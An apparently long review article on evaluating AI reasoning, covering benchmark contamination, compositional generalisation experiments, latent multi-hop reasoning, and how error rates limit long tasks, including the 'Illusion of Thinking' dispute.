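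Private test sets are meant to keep the questions away from developers, but testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for benchmarks of proprietary models. Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. Keeping questions private also does not make them unusual, so a private test can still consist of familiar kinds of problems.

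Questions written after a model's training cutoff, the date of its most recent training data, cannot have been in that data. They can be in the training data of later models, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen many published solutions to the AIME 2025 problems. New questions can also resemble old ones, and a later exam may be harder. If a model scores 80% on questions from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones, contamination, meaning that the earlier questions were in its training data, is only one possible reason. Comparing it with a model that has a later cutoff can help, because a change in difficulty should affect both.

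### How contamination raises scores

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test by working the problems out. If 20% of the questions were in its training data and it remembers their answers, it scores 100% on those and 60% on the rest. The total is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, which overstates its ability on new problems by eight percentage points. This overstatement is larger for weaker models, so contamination can also narrow the differences between models.

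*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that many items in popular tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, require only a stored fact or definition. Recall is an appropriate way to answer these items, but researchers are wrong to treat a recalled answer as evidence of reasoning. The paper defines memorisation more narrowly than recall, as the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before, which usually works only if the wording has barely changed.

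Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, but an exact search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders, who usually have no access, can test for recall by withholding the information needed to solve a problem and checking whether the model still answers it. *Reveree* (2026) did this for reverse-engineering challenges, where the task is to analyse a program and recover a hidden string called a flag. On picoCTF, a set of such challenges, models could produce flags from the description alone. They showed very little recall on another set, NYU-CTF.

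*Reveree* also renamed the challenges and paraphrased their descriptions, then retested each model on those it had solved before. On picoCTF, the set with clear signs of recall, this changed the success rate by at most five points. The models had apparently memorised some answers but could still work through the challenges without the familiar wording. A test based only on rewording would therefore have missed the contamination. Retesting only solved challenges also has a drawback, because ordinary variation between attempts can only lower the success rate.

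Weak checks, as well as contamination, can raise scores. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that a substantial share of successes on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, came from leaked training data or from weak checks that accepted faulty repairs. Hiding the questions would prevent the leaks, but developers would still need better checks to reject faulty repairs.

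### Separating novelty from difficulty and length

Unfamiliar tasks are often harder and longer than familiar ones, so a low score on them does not by itself show a failure to generalise. The cleanest solution is to write familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this with the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics. The researchers wrote 12 questions for each article, then made ten fictitious versions of it by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers.

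Careless replacements would have changed the difficulty, so the researchers wrote rules for making them. If an article gives fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers still have to add up. Events also have to stay in order, and people's ages have to be realistic. An AI agent prepared drafts, and fifteen people checked them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

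All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several open-weight systems, did worse on the fictitious articles when a question required reasoning about the replaced details. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models rarely gave the answer that was true of the real article, so they were not simply reciting it. Familiar material seems to have helped them in some less direct way.

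The results also suggest that reasoning was not the only difficulty. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell by seven points both on reasoning questions and on questions whose answer was stated in the text. Tighidet and colleagues were right to include the simpler questions as a baseline, because a model that struggles to pick out an invented name will do worse on both kinds.

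When matched versions are not available, researchers need another estimate of difficulty. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a test called ReliabilityBench, in which 189 people in the United States and Britain supplied judgements of difficulty separately from the models' scores. But tasks that people find easy can be hard for a model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) instead revises mathematics tests that range from a single operation to high-school problems, and looks for the hardest one on which a model makes no mistakes.

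To separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliarity, researchers can test short and long tasks in both familiar and unfamiliar forms. If a travel assistant does equally badly on long trips through well-known and little-known airports, the length is the problem. It also matters how researchers measure length. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the size of the input from the number of operations. For example, inserting one number into a list of thirty involves a long input but only one operation.

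For tasks that combine several skills, the most useful comparison is with performance on each skill alone. Suppose an assistant converts fares correctly 90% of the time and checks them against a spending limit correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should get both right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases. If it gets both right in only 50%, combining the skills has lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points.

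Errors in the two skills are rarely quite independent. If one skill fails on 10% of requests and the other on 20%, the joint score is 70% when they never fail on the same request, and it can rise as high as 80% when their failures overlap. A joint score of 50% is below this range, so at least one skill must work less well in the combined task than it did alone.

The intermediate results show where the loss occurs. If the conversion is still right 90% of the time, and the final answer is right only when the conversion is, then the check succeeds after 50 of every 90 correct conversions, or 56%, well below the 80% it achieved alone. The researchers can then supply the correct converted fare. If the check recovers to 80%, the assistant has trouble doing the two steps together rather than with the check itself.

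This method has two common pitfalls. The first is running the separate tests on inputs unlike those in the combined task, since checking a round €400 may be easier than checking a converted €437.62. The second is using too few test cases. With only 20 combined requests, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from 72%. With 200 requests, the margin is about seven points.

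A study by He and colleagues tested small language models on operations that programs use to organise data. In the hardest set, the models had to carry out several branches of a calculation and then merge the results. The models were almost perfect on individual operations, but those trained only on individual operations soon fell to nearly zero accuracy on the combined tasks as the problems grew. An accumulation of ordinary errors is not a convincing explanation, because a model with 99% accuracy on each of a hundred independent operations would still get them all right about 37% of the time.

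### Humanity's First Exam

A model's average score can also hide unreliability on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

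The researchers wrote new questions to avoid contamination and, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), are keeping 432 of the 544 private. At least one of five models available in May and June 2026 had to get an original question wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. These criteria concentrate the exam on known weak spots, so its error rates are not estimates of error rates in everyday use.

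Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They reached 100% on a lenient score, which ignores a failed attempt if another succeeds. On the strictest score, which credits a model for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top model. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

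Some decline is inevitable when a score requires more correct answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all four questions in a family right 89% of the time with one attempt at each. When every attempt must be correct, this falls to 78% with two attempts at each question and 61% with four. The best models did better than this on repeated attempts, so their errors must have been concentrated in a few families that they repeatedly got wrong, while they were reliable on most others.

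Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or mistaking their position or direction, accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols. Rojas reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. A model that misreads a picture may still be able to count, so the text-only families are a better guide to whether it can apply a familiar skill to a slightly different question.

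## Combining known skills in new ways

Long before language models existed, cognitive scientists disputed whether neural networks could recombine what they had learned. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity, meaning that people who can think one thought can also think others made from the same parts. They explained it by proposing that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable symbols, so the symbol for John can stand for either the person who loves or the person who is loved. They accepted that somebody could build a neural network that understood both sentences, but argued that somebody could just as easily build one that understood only the first. They concluded that the theory that minds are such networks did not explain why people always understand both.

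In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When the test commands were a random sample, the networks got over 99% right. Lake and Baroni then trained them on "jump" only by itself, along with thousands of longer commands that used other verbs, such as "walk twice". On longer commands with "jump", accuracy was about 1% at best.

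In 2023, the same two researchers answered the 1988 argument with meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a Transformer on thousands of short exercises, each with a few examples from an invented language and some new instructions to carry out. The words changed meaning from one exercise to the next, so the network had to learn how to combine them instead of memorising them. On a test with invented words, the trained network did about as well as people, who got roughly 80% right. It also got over 99% on the SCAN test with "jump", but it failed on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training. An ordinary Transformer could therefore behave systematically, at least over short sequences, if trained to do so. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the systematicity came from the training and not from the architecture.

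SCAN has since become easy for large pretrained models. In 2022, Google researchers had an OpenAI model break each command into parts and solve them in turn. With 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99% of SCAN right. The open question now is when models recombine their skills and how much they need to have seen first.

### The DataAlchemy experiments

Zhao and colleagues found one of the starkest failures in models that wrote out every intermediate step. They trained the models from scratch on puzzles made from strings of letters, which they generated with their test environment, DataAlchemy, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained.

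Most of the puzzles use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. F2 moves the first letter to the end. A model might receive the string APPL with tags for F1 followed by F2. It should write the intermediate string, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. The exact-match score counts a response as correct only if both strings are completely right.

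| What is new in the test | Example of pairs in training | Example of pair tested | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | F1–F1 | F1–F1 | 100% |
| The combination | F1–F1, F1–F2, F2–F1 | F2–F2 | 0.01% |
| One of the operations | F1–F1 | F1–F2 | 0% |
| Both steps | F1–F1 | F2–F2 | 0% |

In the test where only the combination was new, the models had trained on both operations and on three of the four possible pairs. When given the fourth pair, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models were copying the most similar pair from training. For example, models asked to apply F1 twice applied F1 and then F2.

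Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 always got the right answer for F2 followed by F1, but wrote the wrong intermediate string. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could use the order they knew. The researchers therefore added F3, which reverses the string, because the order of F2 and F3 does affect the result. Models trained on one order of F2 and F3 scored 0% on the other. Models that had practised three of the four pairs of F2 and F3 scored 7% or 9% on the fourth, depending on which pair was missing.

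Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. They tended to keep to the familiar length, so a model that should have turned IGLLQ into TYYDV wrote TYYV. They did better when trained on a range of text lengths. Models also failed when a task required a number of steps they had not been trained on, even if it was fewer. One that had learned to apply F1 twice padded out its working when asked to apply it once.

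For the format tests, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of the question, and insertions caused the largest drop. Some of these edits changed the problem as well as its format, since APPL without one of its letters is a different string. Edits that didn't change the letters or operations had less effect.

A small amount of new training data recovered much of the accuracy the models had lost on new combinations of operations. They quickly learned to handle an unfamiliar pair when it made up just 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training. That would be about 70 examples in a dataset the size of all 456,976 four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, because every new kind of failure would need its own examples. Their warning to developers is fair, but 70 examples can't cover hundreds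 of thousands of strings individually, so the models must have generalised. They probably already had most of what the new pair required.

### What the result implies for large models

The training data allowed a shortcut. If the only missing pair is F2 followed by F2, every training puzzle that starts with F2 continues with F1, so a model can solve all of these puzzles by always applying F1 after F2, without reading the second tag.

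The one-in-ten-thousand success rate fits this explanation. A model using the shortcut would still be right whenever both operations gave the same result, as they do for ANAN, which either one turns into NANA. The first letter of such a string determines the other three, so there are only 26 of them, or 0.006% of all four-letter strings, which rounds to the reported 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the few correct answers to this coincidence. Adding F3 didn't rule out this kind of shortcut, because each experiment still used only two operations. The equivalent shortcut would be right by chance on about 4% of strings, so scores of 7% and 9% are only slightly better.

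With a larger set of operations, a model would be less likely to learn the shortcut. Ten operations make a hundred pairs, and leaving one out still leaves nine possible second steps after the same first step. A model would have to read the second tag to fit the training data, which would give it a good chance on the missing pair too. The 0% scores on unseen operations are even less informative, because neither a model nor a person could know what the tag F2 stands for without having encountered it.

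Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. On a new pair of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%, and neither could handle an unseen operation. After training on two-step puzzles, both failed virtually all puzzles with one or three steps. Pretraining on varied text evidently doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut when its fine-tuning data allows one, which should concern any company that adapts a model to a narrow set of tasks.

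These tests are much weaker evidence about how a general model handles a new task described in plain words. The tags had no meaning for LLaMA and Qwen before fine-tuning, which ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in all. Both models are also small by the standards of 2026. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly coped with the scrambled problems that Golikov and colleagues gave them. They had to combine an odd decoding operation with competition mathematics, and they had probably not practised many such pairs.

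Even very small models can succeed with richer data. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer Transformers from scratch on facts that linked 2,000 invented entities through 200 relations. The training data also included two-hop questions, which combine two facts. For example, in "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", the first hop leads to Mary Shelley and the second to London. Mary Shelley is the bridge entity, which the question does not name.

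The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions, so the models learned them only individually. Models trained to give only the final answer could not combine these facts. Models trained to write the bridge entity first combined them almost perfectly, learned faster, and tolerated some errors in the written steps of their training examples.

Yao and colleagues derive a bound on the error that shows why writing the bridge entity can help. Let X be the question, C the written intermediate step and Y the answer. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are the same. With a written step, this divergence is the sum of two terms:

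D(P_test(C | X) ‖ P_train(C | X)) + the average of D(P_test(Y | X, C) ‖ P_train(Y | X, C)).

The first term is small if the model finds the bridge entity in a familiar way, and the second is small if it gets from there to the answer in a familiar way. A model that gives only the answer must handle the unfamiliar combination in one step. But both terms still depend on X, the whole question, so they are small only if each step works the same way whatever else the question contains. That condition failed in DataAlchemy, where the models' second step had come to depend on the first tag. Writing down NCCY did not help because the models had learned to follow F1 with F2 regardless.

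### Fragments, coverage and variety

Nouha Dziri and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such failures in 2023. They represented problems such as long multiplication as graphs linking each intermediate result to the results it depends on. Problems that models solved tended to have larger parts of their graphs in the training data than problems they got wrong. The researchers concluded that Transformers match memorised fragments of calculation without learning the whole procedure. GPT-4, then the strongest model, multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time when it answered directly.

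That score comes from a 2023 model, but the explanation fits DataAlchemy well if the memorised fragments are whole pairs of operations. It fits the two-hop models of Yao and colleagues only if a fragment can be as small as a single step, and matching fragments that small is hard to distinguish from combining skills. It is therefore useful to ask how large a model's fragments are, because a model that has stored single steps can reuse them in many more places than one that has stored whole sequences.

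Training can also fail because it covers too few combinations. On the film questions described earlier, for example, accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* how specific this coverage may need to be when a model has to answer without writing anything first. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving each person a birthday, university, employer and a few other details, plus one friend and one enemy.

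The models trained on these biographies answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but almost no two-hop questions, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. The researchers then added combined facts to the training text for some of the people, in nine different formats. In one test, a small Llama-style model recalled at least 98% of the single facts about everyone. It correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combined facts, and 1% about people who had not. No format raised the second figure above 2%, and no model could answer three-hop questions.

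Added text that named the friend ("Anna's friend is Ben, who was born in May") did not help by itself, but text that left the friend unnamed ("Anna's friend was born in May") did, perhaps because it resembled the questions. The second kind can also state the answer outright, so a model may only have to memorise it. Karmim and colleagues therefore think their models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. They used one artificial world and models with under a billion parameters. Ordinary text often mentions related facts close together, and nobody knows how far this makes up for missing combinations.

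A model might not need such dense coverage if its training data were varied enough to favour a general method over memorisation. Two operations form only four ordered pairs, so memorising the pairs takes hardly more storage than learning the operations themselves. But 200 operations form 40,000 pairs, so a model has to store far less if it learns each operation once, in a form it can use in any pair. The invented languages that Lake and Baroni used for meta-learning had a similar effect, because memorised meanings soon stopped being useful.

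Size alone does not seem to enable models to combine known skills in new ways. Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, although the larger ones learned additional examples faster. Karmim and colleagues saw no improvement between 124 million and 774 million parameters. The leading models of 2026 are far larger but were also trained on far more varied data, so it is unclear which of the two explains their successes. Training models on combinations of skills may be more effective than training them on each skill separately. In experiments by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning on separate skills did little for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks usually preserved or improved the separate skills.

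### Combining facts without writing them down

A Transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each piece of text. To answer a two-hop question immediately, it must complete both hops in a single pass through those layers. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model has to identify Stevie Wonder in one part of the stack and look up his mother in a later part. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, an early study by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, looked for this process by testing whether an indirect description of Stevie Wonder strengthened a model's internal recall of him, and whether the model then used its stored information about his mother.

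A correct answer is weak evidence that a model combined two facts, because it may have read the combined fact somewhere. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but did no better than chance at combining two of them without writing out their reasoning. They could succeed when one of the two was a real fact from pretraining, so how a model learned a fact seems to affect whether it can combine it with another in this way.

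Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure to particular layers. They taught eight-layer Transformers a set of artificial facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared in other such questions, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had only ever appeared by itself, the models failed however long training continued.

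In these models, the lower layers identified the bridge entity by the fifth layer, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. But when a model learns a fact in isolation, the lower layers can do the whole look-up, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. A fact that has appeared only in isolation is therefore stored in the lower layers, where the first hop takes place, but not in the upper layers, which are needed for the second.

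Two kinds of evidence support this account. First, for single facts, a simple linear formula predicted the final layer's state from the fifth layer's almost perfectly, so the upper layers were doing little more than conversion. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. Second, the researchers found two ways to repair the failure. Training the upper layers to look up the missing facts from internal representations greatly improved accuracy. In the other repair, the upper four layers shared parameters with the lower four, and each question ran through the network twice. The second hop could then use the same stored facts as the first, and the models succeeded on every type of question.

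Writing out the bridge entity has much the same effect without changing the architecture. Once a model has written "Mary Shelley", the name becomes ordinary input, and the lower layers can look up where she was born. This also avoids the extra training needed to learn long silent chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer two-, three- and four-hop questions without writing out the intermediate steps. The training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers required grew linearly. Introducing the questions in order of difficulty reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

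Even fairly large models can fail at a very simple question when they must answer without writing out intermediate steps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion or more tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people and then said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). The models had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and the best models were right about half the time. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, before a model has settled into storing facts in a form that it cannot easily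 combine.

Leading models do better, even when they have to recall the facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions combined facts that rarely occur together, and guessing the most common answer would have been right less than 5% of the time.

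| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The scores for Opus and Gemini come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer. These numbers are irrelevant to the question, but they give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without them, the two-hop scores were lower, at 46% for Gemini and 17% for Opus. Gemini's result is less certain than the others because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to suppress it with an unusual prompt, which could have lowered the score, and some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

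Greenblatt also revisited researcher Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts silently. One of Gao's test questions asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. A harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini was right 80% of the time with the extra numbers in the prompt, while Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

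Later in 2026, Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without writing out the steps. Astra did well on some selected problems that Sol had done badly on, but still did badly on others. Because the problems were selected this way, the results illustrate Astra's limits but can't be used to estimate its overall success rate.

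For most everyday questions, a model can write down the missing fact. The ability to combine facts without writing them down matters more when the model fails to detect that a step is needed. A travel assistant might have the information that a conference is in Lyon and that Lyon's trains are on strike that week, yet recommend the train because nothing prompted it to connect the two facts.

Accuracy also depends on whether models have to recall the facts or can read them in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, using real facts the models had shown they knew. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions correctly, and no more than 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, they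 answered at least 94% correctly for up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi fell to 29% and the other two to chance. With the real names restored, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, they scored between 36% and 71% at six hops.

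## Tasks longer than those seen in training

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish an office task, far more than six hops. Even if a model can perform each step, the chance that it makes a fatal mistake somewhere in the task grows with the number of steps.

### The arithmetic of horizon length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one, so a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, or pᵗ. Horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate s. Setting p to the power H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

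H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks like slow progress on a test of single steps, yet it makes the horizon ten times longer. The researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, because pᵗ shrinks towards zero for any p below 1. Both conclusions follow from the formula. The last column of the table favours LeCun's, since a user who needs 99% reliability can trust a model with 99.9% accuracy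 for only ten steps. (The time horizon published by the evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take people, not by steps.)

None of the assumptions holds exactly in practice. Errors tend to cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has 99.9% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 98% on the other half. Using the average of 98.95%, the formula predicts 12% success over 200 steps. The true figure is 42%, nearly all of it from the easier half. Agents can also notice a mistake and repair it, which lengthens the horizon. But accuracy may fall as a task goes on, and one cause is the model's earlier mistakes.

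### How mistakes lead into unfamiliar situations

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's examples. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how large the total penalty for its mistakes could be over a task of T steps. Suppose the penalty at each step is at most 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. After one mistake, the learner may face a situation that its training data doesn't cover, and it may keep making mistakes until the task ends.

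A mistake at step t can therefore raise the total cost by up to T − t + 1. Summing ε × (T − t + 1) over all steps gives ε × T(T + 1)/2, so the total cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. (Ross and Bagnell state the slightly looser bound εT².) With one mistake per thousand steps, the expected extra cost is up to about 5 over 100 steps and about 20 over 200.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner attempts the task itself, and the expert then labels the situations it reached with the right action. Developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The learner is thus trained to respond to the results of its own typical mistakes. If a single mistake can add at most u to the total loss, the bound becomes roughly uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. Here ε is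 measured in the situations that the learner reaches. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, for example if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

Language models have a similar weakness, called exposure bias. During pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts the next token after text that somebody else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy in 2015. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains the model in situations the model creates, but with a reward instead of an expert's answer.

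### Running sums and self-conditioning

An agent can fail at a long task because it lacks a fact or chooses a bad plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes both causes. They gave models a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, a model received one word per turn, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the words supplied the plan, so the task tested only how well the model carried out the steps.

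The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, at first without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, it would be getting no more than about 95.5% of turns right. The models stayed almost perfect for many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had trouble keeping a running total while also looking up numbers.

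Accuracy also fell from one turn to the next. Sinha and colleagues gave credit for a correct addition to a wrong total, so the decline was not just old mistakes carried forward. To separate the effect of the conversation's growing length from that of the mistakes it contained, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning, and argue that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

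Increasing model size largely removed the effect of task length, but not the effect of self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors to the history.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training directed them towards correct answers rather than likely continuations. It may also be because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their old answers.

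Simpler remedies worked less well. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still got worse as errors accumulated in the history. Instructions to check previous work had mixed results, because the checks took up space in the context window and contained mistakes. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help, but the model needs nothing older than the latest total for this task. Chen and colleagues point out that on other tasks a harness can summarise or discard old material, at some risk of losing something the model needs.

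In another test, the models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single response. At 80% success, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,940, which shows how small differences per step add up. These models date from 2025, so the figures do not indicate current limits.

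### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one, so the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

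Shojaee and colleagues found that every model they tested fell to almost zero accuracy beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below their output length limits. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

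*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the best-known reply. Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. It correctly objected that the Apple team had counted River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs as failures, even though they have no solution when the boat holds three. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

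Lawsen also argued that the models hit output length limits. At ten tokens a move, however, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a full 12-disk solution, and most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen therefore suggested that the models stop early on purpose, and cited a model that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early cannot explain wrong moves, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake on the ten-disk puzzle, which came after roughly 100 of the 1,023 moves.

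Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Writing this program is a standard textbook exercise, and a computer then carries out the 32,767 moves. The models evidently knew the procedure, but writing it down is a different skill from following it for that many moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Its success rate on Tower of Hanoi still dropped sharply at around eight disks. It did much better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests,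 because one pair can ferry the others across in turn by repeating the same two trips. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences work.

Sinha and colleagues propose that the models in Apple's tests knew the right plan but made mistakes in carrying it out. This fits much of the evidence from both sides, explains why giving them the algorithm did not help, and helps explain the sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of a flawless solution. A model with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles.

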